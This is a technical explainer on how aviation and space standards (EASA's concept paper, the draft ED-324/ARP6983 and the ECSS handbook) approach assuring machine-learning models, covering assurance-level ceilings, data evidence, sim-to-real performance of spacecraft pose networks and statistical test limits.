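Aviation and space bodies have begun to write guidance specifically for learned models, because conventional objectives for low-level requirements and code coverage do not suit them. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets out what the agency expects to require of applicants seeking approval for machine learning in civil aviation. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly drafting a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, with regulators taking part. The ECSS *Machine learning handbook* offers guidelines for European space projects. None of these documents is binding or covers the most critical software.

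### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left arm from system requirements to code, then up the right arm, testing the smallest parts first and the whole system last. For machine learning, EASA and the joint committee both use a W, made of two Vs. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the first V in the joint draft covers the model's requirements, training and verification. The second covers implementing the trained model in software or hardware and integrating it with the rest of the system.

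The process applies to an ML constituent, which is the learned model together with the data processing it needs. For the docking network, the constituent would include the code that crops and scales each camera image. With this boundary, system engineers can set requirements for the constituent as they would for any other part, while specialists follow the new rules inside it. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, a constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece.

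EASA's version of the process has 47 objectives in four groups. Two of the 47 apply only to supervised models, which learn from examples with correct answers, and one applies only to unsupervised models, which learn from examples without answers.

| Group | Objectives | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 10 | State what the constituent must do, in what conditions and with what quality of data |
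| Data management | 9 | Collect, label, prepare, divide and check the data |
| Learning management | 16 | Choose the kind of model and training method, train the model and verify it |
| Implementation | 12 | Convert the model for its target computer and verify it again |

For the docking network, the developers might start by requiring range estimates accurate to within 2% between 200 and 10 metres. They would also define the operational design domain, including the sun angles and camera settings under which the requirement applies. EASA expects the requirements to cover monitoring in service too, so the constituent would need a way to detect images from outside that domain.

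The developers then collect images that match the domain and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to compare candidate models during development. They keep the test set for verification. (The name "validation set" is standard in machine learning, but the set has little to do with validation in the engineering sense.)

Before training, the developers must specify the kind of network, the loss function, how they will choose the initial parameters, and the performance they expect on each data set. They must also set acceptable levels of robustness and stability. Setting these targets early makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result. After training, they measure the network's performance on the test set and check its behaviour against the requirements. They also test whether small changes in an image cause large changes in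 the estimated range, and how well the network performs in adverse conditions such as glare.

At the middle peak of the W, the developers describe the trained model precisely enough for other engineers to implement it. This description partly makes up for the lack of low-level requirements, because a reviewer can check the inference code against it line by line. But the reviewer still can't interpret the model's parameters, so a perfectly implemented model could still estimate range from the brightness of a lamp.

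The second V begins with changes that can affect the network's output. Engineers often store the weights with less precision so that the network fits on a small computer. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to 256 evenly spaced values, each weight can change by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the rounding errors could add up to almost 4 in the worst case. Most of the error would usually cancel, but the developers have to show that it does.

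EASA therefore requires developers to measure the implemented model's performance on the test set again, repeat the stability and robustness checks, and test the model inside the constituent. The inference code must still satisfy conventional standards such as DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers must check whether the implemented model still matches the trained one after the software and hardware are integrated, because they cannot establish this from the separate pieces.

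In the second V, unlike the first, engineers can get a reference answer for any input by running the trained network on it. Repeating the tests after implementation can therefore show that the flight computer reproduces the trained network's outputs, including the wrong ones.

### How the objectives change with the level

EASA tries to deal with unseen inputs by asking for generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model could perform in use than on the data its developers have measured. Write R̂ for the average error on a sample of data and R for the average error over all the conditions of use. A typical bound has this form:

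R ≤ R̂ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ε is the allowance for unseen inputs, and δ is the chance that the bound fails because the sample was misleading. The bound holds only if the sample represents the conditions of use. It also limits only the average error, so the error in one rare kind of lighting could still be large. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to state numerical bounds and then check them on the test set. EASA has also looked for practical ways to do this in a separate research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP).

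The amount of work depends on the assurance level. At each level, an objective can have one of three statuses: the developer must satisfy it with an independent check, must satisfy it without one, or may decide whether to satisfy it. Some objectives also depend on EASA's AI level, so a system that shares decisions with a pilot can face more of them than one that only displays information. For airborne software, EASA appears to apply four of the objectives as follows (DAL stands for development assurance level, which uses the same letters as DO-178C):

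| Objective | What the developer must do | Required at |
|---|---|---|
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets | DAL A to D |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test set | DAL A to D |
| DA-06 | Describe a preliminary architecture for the ML constituent | DAL A to C |
| LM-04 | Provide generalisation bounds in numbers | DAL A to C |

The architecture objective follows the pattern of DO-178C, which also requires an architecture from Level C upward. EASA's treatment of unsupervised models fits the entry for generalisation bounds. The agency initially accepts these models only at DAL D, citing immature methods for meeting LM-04 as one reason. That restriction makes most sense if developers do not have to provide the bounds at DAL D.

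A developer at DAL D therefore needs to show that the model performed well on separate data, but probably not how well it will perform on other inputs. At DAL C, the developer also needs an argument about untested inputs. This is a more sensible use of levels than requiring MC/DC for a neural network, because the additional work at DAL C concerns the network's behavior.

The joint draft also sets different objectives depending on how a failure would affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA criticises the draft for concentrating on the development process rather than on the model installed in the aircraft. The agency would prefer developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model and provide evidence for each. These properties include the model's precision, its expected error and the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to changes in the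 input, its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The criticism resembles the doubt about conventional assurance levels, which prescribe work without establishing a failure rate. SAE International and EUROCAE do describe their approach as performance-based, because they equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds. That goes too far, because safety also depends on which images a network gets wrong. Prescribing development work and measuring performance can still be combined. Tests of the finished model show how it performed on the inputs tried, and development records help to show whether those inputs were a fair sample.

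### Where each document stops

Aviation uses three scales, which need explaining before the ceilings can be compared. DAL applies to aircraft. Ground systems that manage air traffic use the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), both numbered with 1 as the strictest. EASA's list of objectives aligns the three scales as shown here.

| Aircraft | Ground, AL | Ground, SWAL | EASA 2024, supervised | EASA 2024, unsupervised | ED-324/ARP6983 draft, supervised only |
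|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL A | AL 1 | SWAL 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| DAL B | AL 2 | | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| DAL C | AL 3 | SWAL 2 | DAL C accepted; AL 3 and SWAL 2 excluded | Excluded | Accepted |
| | AL 4 | SWAL 3 | Accepted | Excluded | Accepted |
| DAL D | AL 5 | SWAL 4 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA and the joint committee both allow machine learning up to DAL C in aircraft, but the committee's draft goes one level higher than EASA for ground systems. A learned model at SWAL 2 that helps air traffic controllers could therefore fully follow the draft standard and still fall outside what EASA initially accepts.

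EASA's own paper is also inconsistent. The agency places DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2 in the same column, so they carry the same objectives, but it accepts DAL C and excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2. It attributes its ceiling to limited experience with the guidance and the lack of agreed methods for meeting some of the harder objectives. Those reasons apply equally to aircraft and ground systems, so they do not explain the difference. The inconsistency affects whether EASA can recognise the finished standard, since Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants it to cover both kinds of system.

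The joint draft also excludes adaptive models, which continue to learn in service. It covers only supervised models that developers train offline and freeze before use. It does not cover human factors or information security, while EASA's concept paper includes objectives for both.

For European space projects, ECSS excludes only category A software. Its handbook covers both supervised and unsupervised models, without EASA's stricter limit for unsupervised ones. ECSS therefore allows machine learning in software whose failure could do more harm than either aviation limit permits, because category B includes software that could lose the mission or, with a compensating provision in place, kill the crew.

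Suppose a wrong range estimate from the docking network could cause a fatal collision. Without a compensating provision, the network would be in category A and outside the handbook's scope. An independent laser sensor that stopped the approach in time would move the network to category B and bring it within scope. But EASA does not let developers lower the level of software inside an ML constituent, so an aircraft function of the same severity would remain excluded.

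The handbook gives category B projects less support than its scope might suggest. ECSS acknowledges that developers cannot use its standard requirements, which it wrote for deterministic control algorithms, to verify and validate machine learning for critical applications. Category B software counts as critical, so a category B project has guidelines for the learned model but standard requirements that do not fit it, and must work out with its customer how to combine the two.

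NASA's software classes set no limit on how critical a machine learning function may be. The definition of Class A does not exclude a learned model that controls a crewed vehicle. The lack of a limit does not show that NASA considers such a model acceptable, and meeting the agency's MC/DC rule for safety-critical components would provide little evidence that the model works.

### The position in late 2026

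The joint standard, ED-324, is running late. SAE International's first ballot on it closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

As of October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, listed ED-324/ARP6983 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, are due in June 2027. Developers therefore had only a draft to work from, and its ceiling of DAL C could in principle still change.

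EASA has moved from guidance towards rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which puts draft regulatory text out for comment. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

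EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3 systems, which the 2024 paper left for later.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and the proposed third issue among its recent work. It listed no final specifications or second notice, so both were probably still pending. EASA also described a new Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision.

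The delay to ED-324 affects EASA, which hoped to use the standard in its rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency was worried about such a delay before the target date moved from June to December. Until the standard is ready, EASA can approve projects individually by attaching special conditions based on the concept paper's objectives.

The FAA has worked through individual applications from the start. Under its issue paper process, an applicant and the agency agree in writing on how to show that a new kind of product meets existing rules. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, used the process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company chose a DAL D function in which the pilot makes the final decision, so that it and the agency could concentrate on the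 new kinds of evidence.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results against the requirements. The FAA agreed to a method of compliance based on this evidence and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The network had to meet the full requirements even though it was only one component of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard the project as proof that existing processes can certify new machine learning functions, although one of the three, Cofer, works for Collins.

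The example is encouraging but narrow. The developers could presumably use the conventional algorithm to find the correct altitude for any flight they wanted to test, an advantage the docking network lacks. Bad advice from the network in the example would also have minor consequences. The example provides little evidence about networks that interpret camera images, and even less about those that act without a pilot's consent.

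The FAA's roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, sets no ceiling equivalent to EASA's, but in practice the agency starts lower. It advises applicants to begin with less critical functions, such as advice at DAL D, and expand as confidence grows. It will initially approve only learned systems, whose parameters are fixed, and not learning systems, which continue to change.

ECSS noted in its November 2024 handbook that neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished standards for engineering and qualifying AI, and that each project had to define its own. NASA's current software directive, NPR 7150.2D, is due to expire in March 2027.

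### For and against a ceiling

The main argument for a ceiling is that nobody yet knows how well the new assurance methods work. A team can follow the W-shaped process correctly and still produce a dangerous model, because the process omits an important check or because a required check is less informative than it seems. A ceiling of DAL C keeps such a model out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, which limits the harm from errors in the guidance as well as errors in the model.

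SAE International and EUROCAE reason similarly, presenting the ceiling and the requirement to freeze models before use as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The usual aircraft hazard analysis still comes first, and developers cannot use the draft if that analysis assigns a level above DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for DAL A or B.

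That lack of agreement is a practical reason for a ceiling. The committee could easily require more documents and independent reviews for DAL A, but it would also have to specify what additional evidence about a model's behaviour justifies trusting it with an aircraft full of people. Without such evidence, a DAL A label would suggest more confidence in the model than is justified.

Critics can object that a ceiling accounts only for the harm a model might cause and not for the harm it might prevent. Learned models attract interest partly because they can do things that conventional software does poorly, such as interpreting camera images in bad visibility. EASA's September 2026 paper acknowledges that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the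 final report of an American research project, reports great potential in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems. A ceiling is likely to matter for these functions.

Suppose crews docking by hand dangerously misjudge the range once in 1,000 approaches, and a network would do so once in 5,000. Over 10,000 approaches, the network would reduce the expected number of dangerous errors from ten to two. A rule that excluded the network because its failures could be catastrophic would leave crews using the more dangerous method.

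It is hard to confirm that the network's error rate is one in 5,000. The average can also hide failures that occur together. Human misjudgements may be scattered across many kinds of approach, while the network might fail every time the sun is at a certain angle. Spacecraft with the same network would then share this weakness. A fair comparison has to cover the conditions in which each option fails as well as how often.

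Even so, the critics have a point about how much evidence is necessary. Showing that a model outperforms an existing method that fails once in 1,000 attempts takes far less evidence than showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Yet a ceiling sets the same limit whether the model would replace an unreliable procedure or software with decades of safe service.

EASA may be preparing to take benefits into account. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue, describes a provision for net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the assurance level it requires by one step, though not below a set minimum. A special board at EASA would judge each case. The provision answers part of the objection, but it would not apply to the most critical functions, whose failure would be most catastrophic.

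How much a limit on the assurance level restricts the use of a model depends on what the model would do. A model that adds a warning to an otherwise unchanged system may receive a low assurance level, provided that losing the warning leaves the crew no worse off and false alarms do little harm, so it can provide its benefit within the limit. The limit is more restrictive when the model would replace an existing critical function or take control from it.

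Another objection is that a ceiling prevents engineers from gaining the experience that would justify raising it. EASA promises to revisit its limit once it has more experience, but experience at DAL C will not necessarily show what DAL A requires. A model that recommends an altitude may run for years without receiving the kinds of input that would test a landing system. Engineers could gain more relevant experience by running a model for a critical function alongside the existing system without letting it control anything. According to the same blog post, the proposed third issue allows for such "shadow operations" as a source of real-world data.

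On balance, the case for an initial ceiling is stronger at the top of the scale than just below it, because a mistake in the guidance there could kill many people and no committee has agreed what evidence would be enough. The documents set their ceilings at different levels, and EASA accepts one level while excluding two others that carry the same objectives. The exact level of each ceiling reflects caution and negotiation more than any measured limit on what learned models can safely do.

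## Evidence about training data and operating conditions

A learned model has no low-level requirements, so its response to an image depends on the examples in its training set. If none of them shows the station with the sun behind it, the model has not learned to handle that view, and reading the high-level requirements would not reveal the gap.

According to ECSS, a model may give wrong answers in conditions missing from its training data, and testing won't reveal errors in conditions missing from the test data. The two gaps are likely to occur together, because a team that collects training and test images in the same way will tend to miss the same conditions in both.

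### What to check in a data set

The *Machine learning handbook* lists general qualities of data, such as accessibility, timeliness and traceability, but ECSS acknowledges that these are hard to assess directly in a specific project. Four narrower properties cover most of what an assessor needs to know.

| Property | Meaning | How the docking images could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data include every condition in which the model must work, with no missing records | No image shows the station in front of the bright Earth |
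| Representativeness | The examples resemble what the model will receive in use, in realistic proportions | Computer-generated images look cleaner than the camera's |
| Label accuracy | Errors in the recorded answers are much smaller than the error the model may make | The recorded range is half a metre out |
| Independence of the test set | Nothing about the test examples has influenced the model | Training and test images come from the same approach |

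The most doubtful property of a dataset depends on its source. According to ECSS, data from real operations are representative but often have missing values or labels. Simulators can produce any number of labelled images, but these may not look like real ones. Laboratory photographs come from real equipment, but they take a long time to collect, and the light and temperature differ from those in space.

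Label accuracy limits what a test can establish. At a range of 10 metres, the docking network's 2% limit on range error is 0.2 metres. If the recorded ranges may themselves be wrong by 0.3 metres, a test against them cannot show whether the network meets the requirement. *Training Datasets Generation for Machine Learning* (Lebreton, Ahrns and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem with images from a Moon landing. The recorded camera positions came from other sensors on the lander, which were less precise than the vision system needed to be.

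ECSS advises developers to keep the test set independent by using it only once, on the best candidate model, and by leaving out artificially altered copies of other images. Developers commonly reserve about 10% of their examples for testing when they have fewer than 10,000, while 1% can be enough when they have more than a million.

How developers divide the images between training and test sets matters at least as much as the percentage in each. A camera on an approaching spacecraft takes many nearly identical successive pictures. If developers divide these at random, most test images will closely match a training image, and a network that has memorised its examples will score well. Developers can avoid this by keeping all the images from each approach in a single set.

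### An operational design domain for the docking camera

Developers can judge completeness only against a list of the conditions that the data should cover. The operational design domain provides that list, as ranges for quantities that engineers can measure and permitted values for everything else. For the docking camera it might begin like this, with figures that are only illustrative:

| Condition | Limits | Bands for counting images |
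|---|---|---|
| Range to the station | 200 to 10 metres | 8 |
| Sun angle, between the directions to the sun and the station | 30° to 180° | 5 |
| Target attitude, meaning how the station is turned relative to the camera | Within 15° of the planned attitude on each of three axes | 27 (3 per axis) |
| Exposure time | 1 to 20 milliseconds | 4 |
| Sensor noise | Up to 2% of full brightness | 3 |

The sun is directly behind the camera at a sun angle of 180°, while at small angles it appears close to the station in the image and causes glare. The noise limit should allow for the radiation damage the sensor will have by the end of the mission.

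The bands give 8 × 5 × 27 × 4 × 3 = 12,960 combinations, so a set of 60,000 images would average fewer than five for each. Even if every combination were equally likely, a random set would leave about 125 of them empty. Some combinations may never occur, such as a long exposure in full sunlight, and developers can exclude these with a written reason. For the remaining empty combinations, they must either obtain more images or narrow the domain, for example by forbidding approaches with a sun angle below 45°. Narrowing the domain makes the network easier to assure but reduces the times at which the spacecraft can dock.

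Developers can fill every box in the table above and still be overconfident, because they only count images for the conditions they thought to list. The table has no row for a failed lamp, dirt on the lens or a visiting spacecraft at the next port. Deciding which conditions belong in the domain is part of validation, and it depends more on knowing how dockings go wrong than on expertise in data.

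### Why flight data are scarce

The cost of reaching space rules out collecting training images on demand. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) contrasts this with driving, where a carmaker that lacks images of snow can send a car somewhere snowy. According to *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), it is impractical to collect images in space labelled with the target's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Data for landings are even more limited, which *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) attributes to the small number of missions and the difficulty of labelling. There may be no close images of an asteroid's surface until the first spacecraft arrives.

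Faults are scarce because engineers work hard to prevent them. ESA (2024) reports that teams looking for anomalies in telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground, have little information about known anomalies. They usually model normal behaviour and flag large deviations from it. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes telemetry as noisy, irregular and highly imbalanced, with far more normal readings than anomalous ones.

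This imbalance can give a detector high accuracy even if it finds no anomalies. In *Hera AI FDIR*, Malek (2025) trained a detector for the wheels that turn ESA's Hera spacecraft on 100,000 samples, validated it on 20,000 and tested it on another 20,000. If 20 of the test samples were anomalous, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. A better test would report the share of anomalies detected and the number of false alarms separately. Malek left out temperature data partly because the first month of readings was missing.

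### How networks perform outside the simulator

Two image data sets of the Tango satellite, which flew on the PRISMA mission, provide the best measurements of how models trained on simulated data perform on other data. Stanford University and ESA based international competitions on them. The first set, SPEED, contains 15,000 synthetic images and 300 laboratory photographs of a mock-up of the satellite. *Computer vision tasks for intelligent aerospace missions* (2024) explains that the photographs covered too few poses and lighting conditions for a thorough test.

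SPEED+ followed in 2021 with 59,960 synthetic images and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model. The photographs consist of 6,740 "lightbox" images, with soft light like that reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 "sunlamp" images, with harsh reflections from a direct lamp. According to *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), entrants in the 2021 competition received labels for the synthetic images but not for the photographs.

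*Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) lists the average orientation errors of the competition winners and later systems, including EagerNet, the Stanford laboratory's SPNv3, and a 2026 system by Bergia and colleagues.

| System | Year | Laboratory images in training | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
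| Competition winners (a different team for each group) | 2022 | Yes, without labels | 3.19° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| SPNv3, three large networks combined | 2024 | No | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| Bergia and colleagues | 2026 | No | 3.27° | 4.06° |
| Bergia and colleagues, with self-training | 2026 | Yes, without labels | 2.57° | 3.25° |
| Church and Nikolian | 2026 | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

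The teams tested in different ways. Bergia and colleagues reported results for only part of the laboratory images, and Church and Nikolian gave their network images already cropped around the satellite using the correct answers. A spacecraft would have to find the satellite first, so Church and Nikolian's figures exclude one source of error. Even so, progress since 2022 is considerable. Church and Nikolian's best system had an average position error of about 0.7% of the distance on lightbox images and 1.1% on sunlamp images.

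Despite these averages, the same system was wrong by more than 30° on 0.10% of lightbox images (roughly seven photographs) and 0.21% of sunlamp images (roughly six). Tango is nearly symmetrical, and such errors often give its mirror image. For some versions of a smaller network, one impossible position estimate, at least 500 metres out, accounted for most of the average position error. The failures that Church and Nikolian show for their smaller networks occurred on images that were nearly black or full of glare, so a spacecraft in bad light could receive several wrong estimates in a row.

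The test set was not fully independent either. SPEED+ has no separate photographs for development, so Church and Nikolian, like earlier researchers, compared settings on the test photographs. As a check, they chose how to run the network using only the even-numbered photographs and measured its error on the odd-numbered ones. The errors, 1.22° and 1.52°, were close to the original results. This is reassuring about how they chose to run the network, but the check did not cover their earlier choices about training.

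Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured a different loss, in how well a system indicates its own uncertainty. They used conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on labelled examples into a margin around each new answer. Their network locates 11 known points on the satellite and gives each a confidence p. For each labelled calibration image, they calculated a score:

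s = max over the 11 points of (p × distance between estimated and true position)

They then chose a threshold τ just large enough that about 90% of the scores fell at or below it. For a new image, they drew a circle of radius τ/p around each estimated point and accepted every pose that put all 11 points inside their circles. If the new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the accepted poses will include the true one at least 90% of the time.

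The guarantee failed when the researchers calibrated on synthetic images and tested on photographs. They then used CycleGAN, an image-translation program, to make the synthetic images look like laboratory photographs without changing the pose, and calibrated again.

| Photographs | Calibration images | Target | True pose included | No pose fits (a warning) | True pose excluded without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
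| Lightbox | Synthetic | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | Synthetic | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Lightbox | Translated | 90% | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | Synthetic | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| Sunlamp | Translated | 90% | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

The last column matters most for docking, because the guidance software would have no basis for rejecting those estimates. Translation greatly reduced their number, but the wider circles made the position estimates less precise. At the 90% target, the median position error on lightbox images rose from 0.026 to 0.118 metres.

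Translation also leaves the guarantee incomplete. Chenni and colleagues explain that the true share of successes could fall below the target by as much as the difference between the scores on translated and real images. Measuring that difference requires labelled real images, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. They also trained their translation program on the same photographs they used for the test, though without the labels, so the test conditions favoured the method.

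*Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) combines synthetic images with a small number of labelled real ones to make a network more accurate and robust. This suits a mission that can photograph a model of its target beforehand, although those photographs are taken in a laboratory rather than in space.

Lebreton and colleagues trained a network to track how each part of a scene moves between images, and tested it on 3,655 flight images from the Chinese lander Chang'e 3. They trained one version on simulated images and another on photographs of a model lunar surface. Both performed significantly better on the flight images than the same network with its original general-purpose training. But the researchers had copied the lander's trajectory in both training sets, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would perform on a different descent. Images altered by an image-translation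 program gave the worst results, partly because the program made the ground appear to move from one frame to the next. This method worked for single photographs in Chenni and colleagues' study, but it may be unsuitable for a landing sequence.

### Two attempts to assemble the evidence

In the ACTIONS project, the University of York and the company Craft Prospect built a full safety argument for one learned model. The model would run on eight small satellites, detect wildfires and send alerts to the ground. An alert is about 5 kilobytes and a full image is 20.4 megabytes, so 30 alerts could reach the ground in 0.12 seconds, while 30 images would take an eight-minute pass.

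*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called AMLAS, which has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety argument to deploying the model. Each stage produces documents that support one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

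The project began with two hazards: the emergency services could miss a fire, or they could go to a fire that did not exist. It derived four requirements from them:

- locate a fire to within 200 metres
- report it within three hours of its start
- detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument records
- raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month

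The reporting time depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead, so the team assigned only the other three requirements to the model, and only in part. The instrument's best resolution is 10 metres per pixel, so 200 metres is 20 pixels. The data matter so much because a model could meet the 95% requirement on a test set of large fires under clear skies and still miss most small ones.

Hawkins and colleagues describe the result as the first fully developed safety case for a machine learning component. According to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, the team tested a demonstration system in a realistic mission simulator. The project also produced the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, a practical guide to applying AMLAS that covers both the onboard detector and a ground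 system that maps burnt areas.

The argument depends on the four requirements being the right ones, which only a safety case for the whole alert system could establish. The training images came from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat-8 satellites, whose instruments are similar but not identical to the planned one. Tests in a simulator cannot show whether this difference matters. The team planned to compare alerts with other records of fires once the satellites were in service, and to update the model if necessary.

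In a broader project that began in April 2025, ESA, KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space aim to extend the *Machine learning handbook* with a verification and validation plan, a software framework, and trials on telemetry anomalies, vision-based navigation and Earth observation. ESA lists two conference presentations about the project, in April and May 2026, both on telemetry anomalies rather than navigation, where the difference between synthetic and real images is best documented. As of June 2026, the ESA page for the project's code and publications still had only placeholders, so the project had published little that an outside engineer could use.

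The April presentation covered conformal prediction for telemetry. The method may have the same difficulty with telemetry that Chenni and colleagues found with images, because equipment ages and a threshold set in the first year of a mission may not suit the fifth.

### More evidence for more dangerous functions

A project could set stricter data requirements for higher criticality categories. EASA already expects separate training, validation and test sets at every assurance level, which is a sensible minimum. The table below shows how European space projects might build on it.

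| Category | Data evidence |
|---|---|
| D | A written operational design domain, a record of where the data came from, and a separate test set |
| C | Everything for D, plus image counts for each part of the domain, a reason for every gap, measured label errors, and test images from the type of camera that will fly |
| B | Everything for C, plus a test set that people outside the development team collect and keep, separate results for each part of the domain, and flight images before the model gains control |
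| A | Outside the handbook's scope |

The step to category C deals with gaps in the data and differences between synthetic and real images. The step to category B deals with errors that don't show up in an average and with developers who, perhaps unintentionally, fit a model to the test. The test set would also have to grow at each step, because rarer failures take more tests to find.

Shadow operations during the spacecraft's early approaches could supply the flight images that category B requires, even on a first mission. This would take time and require a second way to dock, which a spacecraft should probably have anyway if its crew or mission is at stake.

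If a backup lowers a model's category, less data would be required. A second network trained on the same images should not lower the category, because both networks could fail under the same unfamiliar lighting.

### Checks after retraining

ECSS notes that training involves chance, so retraining with the same process and data can produce a different model. Church and Nikolian trained their largest network three times, changing only the random starting point. The average sunlamp errors ranged from 1.49° to 1.79°, a difference of 20%, while the lightbox errors barely changed. Test results for one version therefore do not apply to the next, and which checks to repeat depends on what has changed.

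| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| The same parameters, sent to the spacecraft again | File integrity, and a few stored images with known outputs |
| A new training run on the same data | The checks above, plus accuracy, robustness, agreement between the trained and flight versions, and any warning threshold based on the old model's errors |
| New or corrected data | All of the above, plus data quality, labels, coverage of the domain and separation of the sets |
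| A new camera, target or range of conditions | All of the above, plus the operational design domain, the requirements and the hazard analysis |

A lower average error rate is not enough to justify replacing a model. Suppose the old version fails on 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 80, but 30 of those 80 are images the old version handled correctly. Engineers need to look at those 30 before the upload, because they may all show the same condition, and operating procedures may rely on the old model's behaviour in that condition.

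Once developers have retrained a model to correct its failures on particular test images, those images no longer provide an independent check because they have influenced the model. A project that expects to update its model in flight should therefore set aside several test sets at the start or plan to collect new ones during the mission.

After uploading a new model in flight, engineers can have the spacecraft run it on stored images and compare its outputs with those from the ground before giving the model any control. Keeping the old parameters on board lets them go back if the new model performs badly.

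A model that retrained itself on board would bypass most of these checks. ECSS considers onboard retraining unlikely in the near future and leaves it outside the handbook's scope, but suggests regularly sending samples of the new training data to the ground for review. Without this review, a model could learn from a broken sensor and treat its readings as normal.

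## What testing can show, and how many tests each level would take

Even if the tests are perfectly representative, a short series of them cannot rule out a rare failure. A docking network that passes 100 tests could still fail once in every 200 approaches. Engineers can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it fails.

### The limit after a clean run of tests

Suppose a landing system fails with the same probability p on every landing, and that one landing has no effect on the next. The chance of n landings without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

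(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A team therefore needs about 3,000 landings without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula) to show that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings. The 95% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in those 3,000 landings.

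For software that runs continuously, T hours of testing without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/T per hour on the failure rate. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, a team would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The table applies the same calculation to civil aviation's targets. DO-178C does not require these tests, and the European space categories have no numerical targets to test against.

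| Level | Target per hour | Clean hours needed | Hours needed if the plan allows one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4 months) | 4,700 (6.5 months) |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 470,000 (54 years) |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 47 million (5,400 years) |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (340,000 years) | 4.7 billion (540,000 years) |

With 100 copies running in parallel, a team could finish the Level C test in four months, but the Level B test would still take 34 years. Aviation's machine learning guidance goes no higher than DAL C, which happens to be about where testing alone stops being practical.

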